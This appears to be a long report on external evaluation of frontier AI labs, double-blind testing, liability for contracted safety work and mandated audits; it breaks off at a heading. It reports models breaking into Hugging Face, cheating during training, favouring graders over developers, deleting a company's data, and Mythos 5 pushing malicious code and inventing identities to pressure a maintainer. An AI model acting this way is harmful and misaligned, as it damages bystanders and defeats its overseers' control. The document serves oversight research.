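METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but they still set many of the conditions of its work. METR (2026) describes its unpaid assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, for which Anthropic gave it ten working days with the model. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on its earlier research and on information from Anthropic, which consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR then drafted a summary for the system card. Anthropic could edit this summary before METR approved the final text. METR could have refused these terms but could not have made Anthropic extend the ten days.

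### Why testing a finished model may come too late

Ten working days was not unusually short. In 2025, some outside evaluators got no access before release, some got less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model and repeat the ones that go wrong. But they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

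OpenAI's most serious known incident of 2026 happened earlier in development, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing them. According to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) on its latest deployment models for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after those two weeks.

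OpenAI let three outside investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, examine what had happened, and METR published their report on 26 August. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* recounts that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the AI agents had shared. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how to fix it. OpenAI addressed the first question itself in a post the same day. It had found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. The public therefore had only OpenAI's own account of why the agents behaved as they did.

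Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Its general case for looking inside the company is similar to that of Brundage and colleagues, but it adds the concern that a model could tamper with its successor's training.

Apollo had made a related argument about training in July. It expects that in some models a tendency to deceive will peak partway through training and no longer be visible by the final version. A developer that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned only to write reasoning that looks harmless. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to see intermediate versions of the model, the training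 data, and a record of what the developer did about each warning sign. Testing only one version would have missed a change that Apollo found in its own study of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time.

The argument about timing is hard to dispute, since a test before release cannot prevent something that has already happened. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had complete access to its own training run, and its analysis of the cheating relied on a later search that the company had improved with hindsight. Apollo also intends to do such assessments itself, so it would benefit if developers accepted its argument.

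### What the companies promised in September

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators closer access within weeks of the investigation. Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman then said on 12 September that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Anthropic, include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could fulfill it by hiring an evaluator and giving them very little access.

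Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November.

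### How the agreements compare

| Agreement | Main question | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (November report) | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, and is AI the cause? | Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Do models try to subvert their developers' controls, and would OpenAI notice? | Apollo needs confirmation before publishing what staff tell it |
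| METR at OpenAI | How did models misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

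EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. For METR's assessment published in November, Anthropic supplied internal training measurements and scores for unreleased models, and could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models in that assessment.

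Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement. Transluce staff will use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts and some of the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves each member of the team and covers computing costs, but pays no fee. Transluce can ask for more access and OpenAI can refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

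Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. METR's assessment at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If Apollo's six people all work full-time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks. Both are far more than a test lasting a few days allows, though an embedded evaluator spends part of that time learning how the company works.

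Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI and change its methods as it learns more, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access. If a smaller run produced worse behaviour, the first phase would not cover it. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

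OpenAI lists Goodfire as an assessor alongside the other three, but Goodfire's work is closer to operational safety work than to assurance. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's staff will use the findings to improve safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

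METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

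The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may misremember a training run or repeat a rumour. Requiring Apollo to tell OpenAI about an unapproved contact is harder to justify on those grounds. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a problem would probably not raise it with Apollo if Apollo had to tell OpenAI first.

Anthropic may redact any non-public information in METR's reports without METR's consent. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public material.

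Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, a restriction that could matter more than any single redaction. If it discovered that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's testers, it could not publish that result. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it. The committee is above OpenAI's managers but is still part of the same organisation.

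Apollo, Transluce and METR, in its work at Anthropic, have all kept the right to tell readers when restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". It prevents a developer from removing the main support for a conclusion and letting readers think they have seen everything, although the evidence itself stays hidden. It depends on evaluators being willing to complain about a company whose offices they work in.

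### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

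OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

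The critics are right if the programme is judged by Altman's words, because an ordinary employee can talk to a colleague without telling management and reads far more than a selected set of files. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomed the programme because OpenAI had chosen credible assessors without being forced to. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. That assessment will be a better test of whether the pilot was a first step towards the original promise or a substitute for it.

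Even employee-like access would not determine what the public learns. Employees see a lot but usually can't publish any of it. METR had better access at Anthropic than critics think the assessors have at OpenAI, yet its report shows how much a developer can still keep from the public.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up its own development enough, a company could have little time to find a dangerous fault in one model before it builds the next.

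The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, so most of it happened before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

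Part of the evidence is public. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

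Anthropic redacted the rest, including most of what METR found most informative. METR lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of the company's bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it could not describe. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in weighing the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it.

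Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors would like to know how Anthropic doubled its pace, and telling them could speed up the race that worries safety researchers. But Anthropic alone decided which details qualified, so readers cannot tell whether it removed more than necessary. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

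The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses it when both progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this report or see the redacted evidence. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

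Her conclusion shows how much an informed reader can work out, but it relies on METR's overall judgement. The benchmark estimates alone range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they cannot establish whether the true figure is above or below two. METR also compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the baseline in Anthropic's policy. The evidence that would narrow the range is probably in the material Anthropic removed.

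METR's access was still useful because it let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private version that were missing from the public report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

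In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had judged the report's conclusion inadequately supported and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The redaction right has not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic, although it can make the grounds for a disagreement hard to assess.

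| What readers can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|
| How much the benchmark estimate changes under different assumptions | The redacted measurements and how METR weighed them |
| Which kinds of important evidence are missing | Whether each redaction was necessary |
| Whether METR's overall conclusion differs from Anthropic's | METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration |

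METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it, and they still don't know the split. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

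METR criticised redactions even though it noted that doing so could affect its future access to companies. A smaller evaluator with less money and no other projects might not take that risk.

### How much evidence evaluators should publish

Redaction does not always remove the most important evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Whether redaction removes important evidence probably depends largely on the subject. A company can admit that its agents cheat on hard tasks without helping its competitors much, but a detailed account of why its research has sped up could help them a great deal.

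Evaluators disagree about how much of their evidence they should publish. Apollo Research argues that an independent party could review sensitive training records and report only its conclusion, which would make a developer's claims more credible without revealing secrets. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own view of the difficult scientific questions.

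Cotra gives three reasons. Developers could learn from each other's safety practices, which they struggle to do in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. And the public could evaluate the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. The Hugging Face investigators tried to work this way, although she admits that they published their methods without the prompts or code they used.

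Apollo's approach can work when readers have good reason to trust the evaluator. But embedded evaluation is new, and a reader who sees only conclusions cannot tell a careful evaluator from a careless or overly friendly one. Cotra's approach is therefore the better default while evaluators are building a track record, even if some commercial secrets have to stay out of their reports.

### AVERI's double-blind test

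Secrecy can also prevent an evaluator from testing a model properly. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* calls this the mutual privacy problem. An evaluator that tests a model over an ordinary connection reveals its questions to the developer. It could avoid this by running its own copy, but developers almost never provide one.

In the summer of 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tried a technical solution with Google. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. They put both the model and the questions inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read.

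AVERI and Google first agreed on the code that the enclave would run. The hardware then produced a signed record of the code it had loaded, so each side could check that the other had not changed it. AVERI sent its questions and Google sent the model, both in encrypted form. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

Some of the code was secret too, because Google did not want to reveal how it runs its model. But hidden code might have copied AVERI's questions and sent them out. The engineers therefore divided the code into small pieces and let the hidden ones use only functions from an approved list, none of which could reach the network. AVERI could then approve code it was unable to read, knowing that the code could not pass on its questions.

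The pilot did not fully achieve this. Adapting all of Gemini's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict. AVERI also had to trust Google to some extent, because Google's own services signed and verified the record of what the enclave had loaded. The encryption should add less than 5% to the computing cost. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, which may get cheaper with practice.

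The scope was small. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and fitted on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. AVERI accepted no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published the model's safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe the model was. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions. Still, the work was a real advance on a 2024 demonstration that used five questions and GPT-2, a very old model.

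Double-blind testing is most promising where the test questions are dangerous or secret, such as a government's tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. It would have helped METR less at Anthropic, where METR had already seen the private records but could not publish them. An enclave could run an agreed calculation on such records and release only the answer, but it could not show whether Anthropic had supplied the right records or left some out.

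## Who is liable when contracted safety work fails

Suppose a hospital buys an AI model that an outside firm has tested, and a flaw the firm missed exposes patients' records. The hospital could blame the developer for releasing the model, the firm for missing the flaw, or both. The law on AI evaluation has not settled who is liable, but banking, drug trials and medical devices have each dealt with a similar problem.

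| Field | Who answers after contracting out | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The bank, for everything | Its supervisor |
| Drug trials | The contractor, for each duty the sponsor transfers in writing | The drug regulator |
| Medical devices | The manufacturer, and sometimes the certifier too | Patients, through the courts |

### Banks keep the duty

In June 2023 the main American bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued joint guidance on hiring outside firms. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* says a bank remains fully responsible for operating safely and obeying the law when it pays someone else to do a job. Those duties are binding, although the guidance itself is advice about managing risk.

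The rule that a bank remains responsible for work it outsources makes sense because the bank chooses the vendor and keeps the savings, while its customers have no say. If responsibility passed to the vendor, a bank could shed its obligations by hiring the cheapest firm willing to take them on.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the agencies behind the 2023 guidance, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in 2020, when similar guidance was already in place. The bank had closed two data centres and hired a moving company to dispose of the equipment, though the company had no experience of destroying data. Some of the equipment was later offered for sale online with customers' information still on it. The fine was partly for choosing and supervising the vendor badly.

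The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, puts the same principle into law for banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy technology from outside. Under Article 28, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 28 DORA*, these firms "remain fully responsible" at all times for meeting their obligations. EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, has confirmed that they cannot delegate those obligations.

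EIOPA answered a question about technology providers that doubted DORA's contract terms applied to them because they already had to follow a separate cybersecurity law. It said that the other law made no difference, and that no other contract or policy may limit the right to audit a provider where DORA requires that right. A firm that is responsible for a vendor's work therefore also has the right to inspect it.

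This kind of rule determines who is accountable to the supervisor, and the bank can still sue its vendor afterwards. A customer who lost money may not get any of it back, because a fine goes to the government.

### Drug companies can transfer a duty in writing

A company testing a new drug on people in the United States, called the sponsor, often hires a contract research organisation to recruit doctors, monitor the trial and collect the data. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.52, lets the sponsor transfer any or all of its obligations to that contractor.

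The transfer has to be in writing. If the sponsor hands over only some of its obligations, the document must describe each one, and any obligation it leaves out stays with the sponsor. The two companies therefore cannot each claim that a forgotten task belonged to the other. If the contractor fails in the duties it takes on, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against it directly, just as it could against the sponsor.

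In 2009 the FDA criticised the monitoring of trials of the antibiotic ceftobiprole. It sent separate warning letters to the sponsor, a research company owned by Johnson & Johnson, and to ICON, the contractor that had monitored the trials. Outsourcing the monitoring exposed ICON to FDA action but did not shield the sponsor from it.

But a written transfer does not settle who knew what. In a large trial of another antibiotic, Ketek, a doctor in Alabama fabricated data. The sponsor, Aventis, had hired a contractor, PPD, to monitor the trial. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had worked for PPD, told a congressional committee in 2008 that both PPD and Aventis knew about the fraud. Aventis maintained that it had not suspected fraud. The FDA had sent its warning letter to the sponsor, by then called Sanofi-Aventis.

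### Breast implants and the duty of a certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system before the company could sell the implants, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do this. PIP collapsed in 2010 after the fraud came to light, so TÜV Rheinland became the obvious company for patients to sue.

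One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, asked the German courts for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always by appointment, and had never examined its business records or tested its implants. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

The European Court of Justice ruled in her case in February 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier that saw evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its own obligations. The court also recognised that the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, but whether a patient could claim damages depended on national law.

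Schmitt lost in Germany a few months later. In another PIP case in 2020, however, Germany's highest civil court accepted that a certifier could owe patients damages for breaking these rules.

French courts took longer to decide. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that in 2015, and France's highest court quashed the reversal in 2018. In May 2021, more than a decade after the implants came off the market, the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and had to compensate victims. The company had argued throughout that PIP deceived it too.

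An AI evaluator can also see only what a developer shows it, so the European court's distinction is useful here. Blaming an evaluator for missing a test result that the developer had hidden would be harsh, but an evaluator that noticed signs of hidden results and signed its report anyway would be much harder to defend. However, PIP could not legally sell its implants without TÜV Rheinland's approval, whereas most AI developers can release a model without an outside evaluator's approval. A court could reasonably conclude that a voluntary evaluator had promised the public less.

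### What an injured person would have to prove

Without a special rule for AI, the hospital in the opening example would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and as a result caused a kind of harm the law compensates. A missed flaw does not prove negligence, since a careful evaluator with three days and a capped number of queries will still miss some flaws.

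In a claim against an evaluator, the duty of care is often the hardest part to establish. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court decided that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on the accounts when buying the company's shares. The judges worried about exposing auditors to claims from anyone who read their work, and anyone can read a published AI evaluation too. Courts are usually more willing to find a duty when carelessness causes physical injury, which is one reason the implant cases are not a reliable guide to a claim over leaked records.

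The developer is easier to sue because it built the model and decided to release it. But a company that takes reasonable care in hiring an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's carelessness. The main exception is a non-delegable duty, which leaves the company liable even if the contractor was the one who was careless. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council owed her a non-delegable duty because she was in the school's care during school hours and had no control over whom it hired.

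Members of the public have no control over a developer's choice of red team, just as a pupil has no control over a school's choice of swimming teacher. But the public is not in a developer's care in the way a pupil is in a school's, and courts are cautious about extending the duties that make an organization liable for its contractors' negligence. They may not need to extend them for AI, because a developer that released a model after a superficial test could be negligent through its own decision, whatever the testers did.

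### How a contract moves the bill

The developer and evaluator can agree in advance who will pay. An indemnity is a promise by one of them to cover the other's losses if an outsider sues. A liability cap limits how much one can recover from the other, often to a multiple of the fee.

Suppose the hospital loses $10 million, and a court finds both companies negligent and puts the developer's share of the blame at 70%. In England and some American states, the hospital could collect the full $10 million from either company and leave the two to divide the loss between themselves. If it collects from the developer, how much each company ends up paying depends on their contract.

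| Contract term | Developer's final cost | Evaluator's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing agreed | $7 million | $3 million |
| Evaluator's liability to the developer capped at its $200,000 fee | $9.8 million | $200,000 |
| Developer indemnifies the evaluator | $10 million | Nothing |
| Evaluator indemnifies the developer, without a cap | Nothing | $10 million |

The last line holds only if the evaluator can pay $10 million. If it can't, the developer pays the rest, because the hospital never signed the contract and can still collect from the developer. For the same reason, a cap in the contract protects the evaluator only from claims by its client, not from a direct suit by the hospital.

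These terms affect how carefully evaluators work. An evaluator with a low liability cap has less to lose from a superficial test, although its reputation still matters. An evaluator with no cap might refuse to test the most dangerous models, and a small nonprofit would have little choice but to refuse. An indemnity from the developer lets small evaluators take on risky work, but it also gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the company that would pay their legal bills. The contracts between AI developers and evaluators are mostly private, so outsiders usually can't tell which of these incentives apply.

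### Has anyone sued an AI evaluator?

As of early December 2026, no AI evaluator is known to have been sued over a report or to have accepted legal liability for one. The first cases concern developers. Kovacs (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, that OpenAI is being sued over attacks by its agents and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

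The break-ins during Irregular's tests of Claude seem to give stronger grounds for a lawsuit than a flawed report would, because they caused damage. In one of them, a model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic acknowledged in July that both it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". With that statement, Anthropic promised repairs but didn't admit legal liability or release Irregular from any.

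Anthropic's view of the cause changed within weeks. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model, which directed attention to the environment that Irregular had built. By September it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, also in an Irregular environment, and had concluded that its models had reasoned with a bias towards believing the internet was simulated and had acted recklessly. It conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. A company that had settled with Anthropic in August on the basis of the first account would have had good reason to feel misled, even though Anthropic had said its understanding might change.

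Victims also depend on the companies for evidence. The law firm Lowenstein pointed out that the party that caused the incident held the main record of it and reviewed that record only after an unrelated event. The firm advises businesses to check whether their agreements require notice when an incident begins in a vendor's environment and reaches their own. A business with no agreement with either company has no such contractual right to notice. Anthropic did notify the organisations it could reach, and the two it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything themselves.

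The publicity will make it harder for companies to defend against future claims by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what their models did. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. After the summer of 2026, an evaluator that left a hacking test connected to the internet would struggle to argue that it had no warning.

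### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in the same month, during a hacking exercise it was running on a simulated network in late July 2026. AISI is a public body within the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a commercial vendor. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations.

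Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, stopped the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

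AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose, whereas in Irregular's case it was a mistake. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner. Both choices were common in such tests because evaluators want to measure a model's full capabilities. AISI accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour. It had not told the models to leave real people alone, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within bounds. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI had once judged the risk acceptable and admitted that it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

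Anthropic at first avoided the question of fault. It told Axios that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. The two organisations then investigated separately while sharing findings, and both published on 23 October.

Anthropic and the UK AISI each acknowledged that something had gone wrong on their own side of a cybertesting incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recorded that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off, but also acknowledged that the model had gone beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and that the model's alignment had also failed.

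AISI's researchers also recreated the incident in a simulation, which helps to separate the two causes (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. Yet it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

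A lawyer for either side could use these results. The explicit instruction stopped 22 of the 25 attacks, which suggests that AISI could have prevented most of them with a sentence or two. But a model that attacks someone it can identify as a real bystander has a serious defect, and AISI did not train the model. Other developers' models had a similar defect, since six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. The results come from a simulation, and the instruction was in the summary instead of the original task, where a model might have given it more weight.

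If the malicious code had got through and damaged somebody's business, both AISI and Anthropic would have contributed to the harm. AISI would probably have been easier to sue, because it controlled the connection, the instructions and the monitoring, and had described in its own report what it should have done differently. Being a public body would not necessarily have protected it. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that the police owed a duty of care to a passer-by whom officers knocked over while arresting a suspect. A victim abroad might first have had to argue about which country's courts could hear the case. Anthropic could have been liable too, if a court decided it should have detected the defect or set conditions before letting anyone run the model without safeguards.

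Nobody appears to have suffered damage, so a negligence claim would probably fail. AISI still has to answer to Parliament, which can question the institute's officials and the minister responsible for its department. A private vendor that caused the same incident might have had to explain itself only to its client. AISI and Anthropic also gave METR access to review their respective incidents, so an outsider will be able to check both accounts.

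### Which approach AI follows

Anthropic has said that it remains responsible for the safety of its models when it hires Accenture to evaluate Claude, much as banks remain responsible for their vendors' work under the 2023 guidance. But a bank supervisor can demand the vendor's contract and fine the bank, whereas a developer that breaks a voluntary promise mainly risks embarrassment, unless a court treats the promise as evidence of a duty. Where the law starts to require outside audits, a court might also find it easier to compare an evaluator with TÜV Rheinland.

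Until then, developers and evaluators could copy the most practical part of the drug-trial rule by listing in their contract each safety task that the evaluator takes on, such as sealing the test environment or watching the runs. The developer would remain responsible for anything not listed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a step in this direction. After the summer's incidents, the company set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. These requirements help to prevent accidents, but they don't establish who pays if one happens.

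The drug-trial default suits AI because the developer knows the most about its model, usually has the most money and can refuse to hand the model over until the list of duties is complete. But a private list binds only the two companies that signed it, whereas the FDA can act against a contractor that neglects a duty it accepted. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted could not have enforced such a list and might never have seen it. As the moderators in Kenya found, people outside a contract can spend years trying to find out what it says.

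## Laws that require outside audits

AI developers can usually turn down an outside audit, but a few laws now require some companies to have one. The European Union makes large online platforms pay for yearly audits, and New York City requires audits of hiring software. Both laws have been in force long enough to show how companies behave when they have to hire an auditor. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further.

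### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must tell users promptly why they removed a post, handle complaints, publish figures on their moderation, and assess the risks their services create for society. Article 37 requires each company to pay an outside auditor every year to check whether it met these duties.

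Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform chooses its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have done related consulting for the platform in the previous year, and it has to step down after ten years. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the platform itself must verify that the auditor is capable and independent. No regulator licenses the auditors. The European Commission receives the full report, and the platform publishes a version without confidential material.

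Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. According to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), EY audited five of the eight social media platforms: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat.

Auditors gave most of their clients negative opinions. In the first round, Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted negative overall results for 18 of the 19 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives a lower first-round figure of 84%, and counts 19 negative opinions among 23 reports in the second round. Yet Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that companies met more than 85% of the Act's requirements on average in the first round. The figures are compatible because a few failed duties can make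 the whole opinion negative. A platform with 30 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would fail at least one 84% of the time (1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.84).

Negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. The worst results concerned content moderation. In 43% of the second-round reports, auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the platform told users about its moderation decisions on time and explained how to challenge them. An auditor can check that duty by reading a sample of notices.

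The fall from 11% to 6% could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or both. In Gujarat, engineers could check by going back to the same chimney, but the Act provides no routine second check of the auditors' work. KPMG, which counted the opinions, is also one of the auditors.

### What the platform auditors avoided

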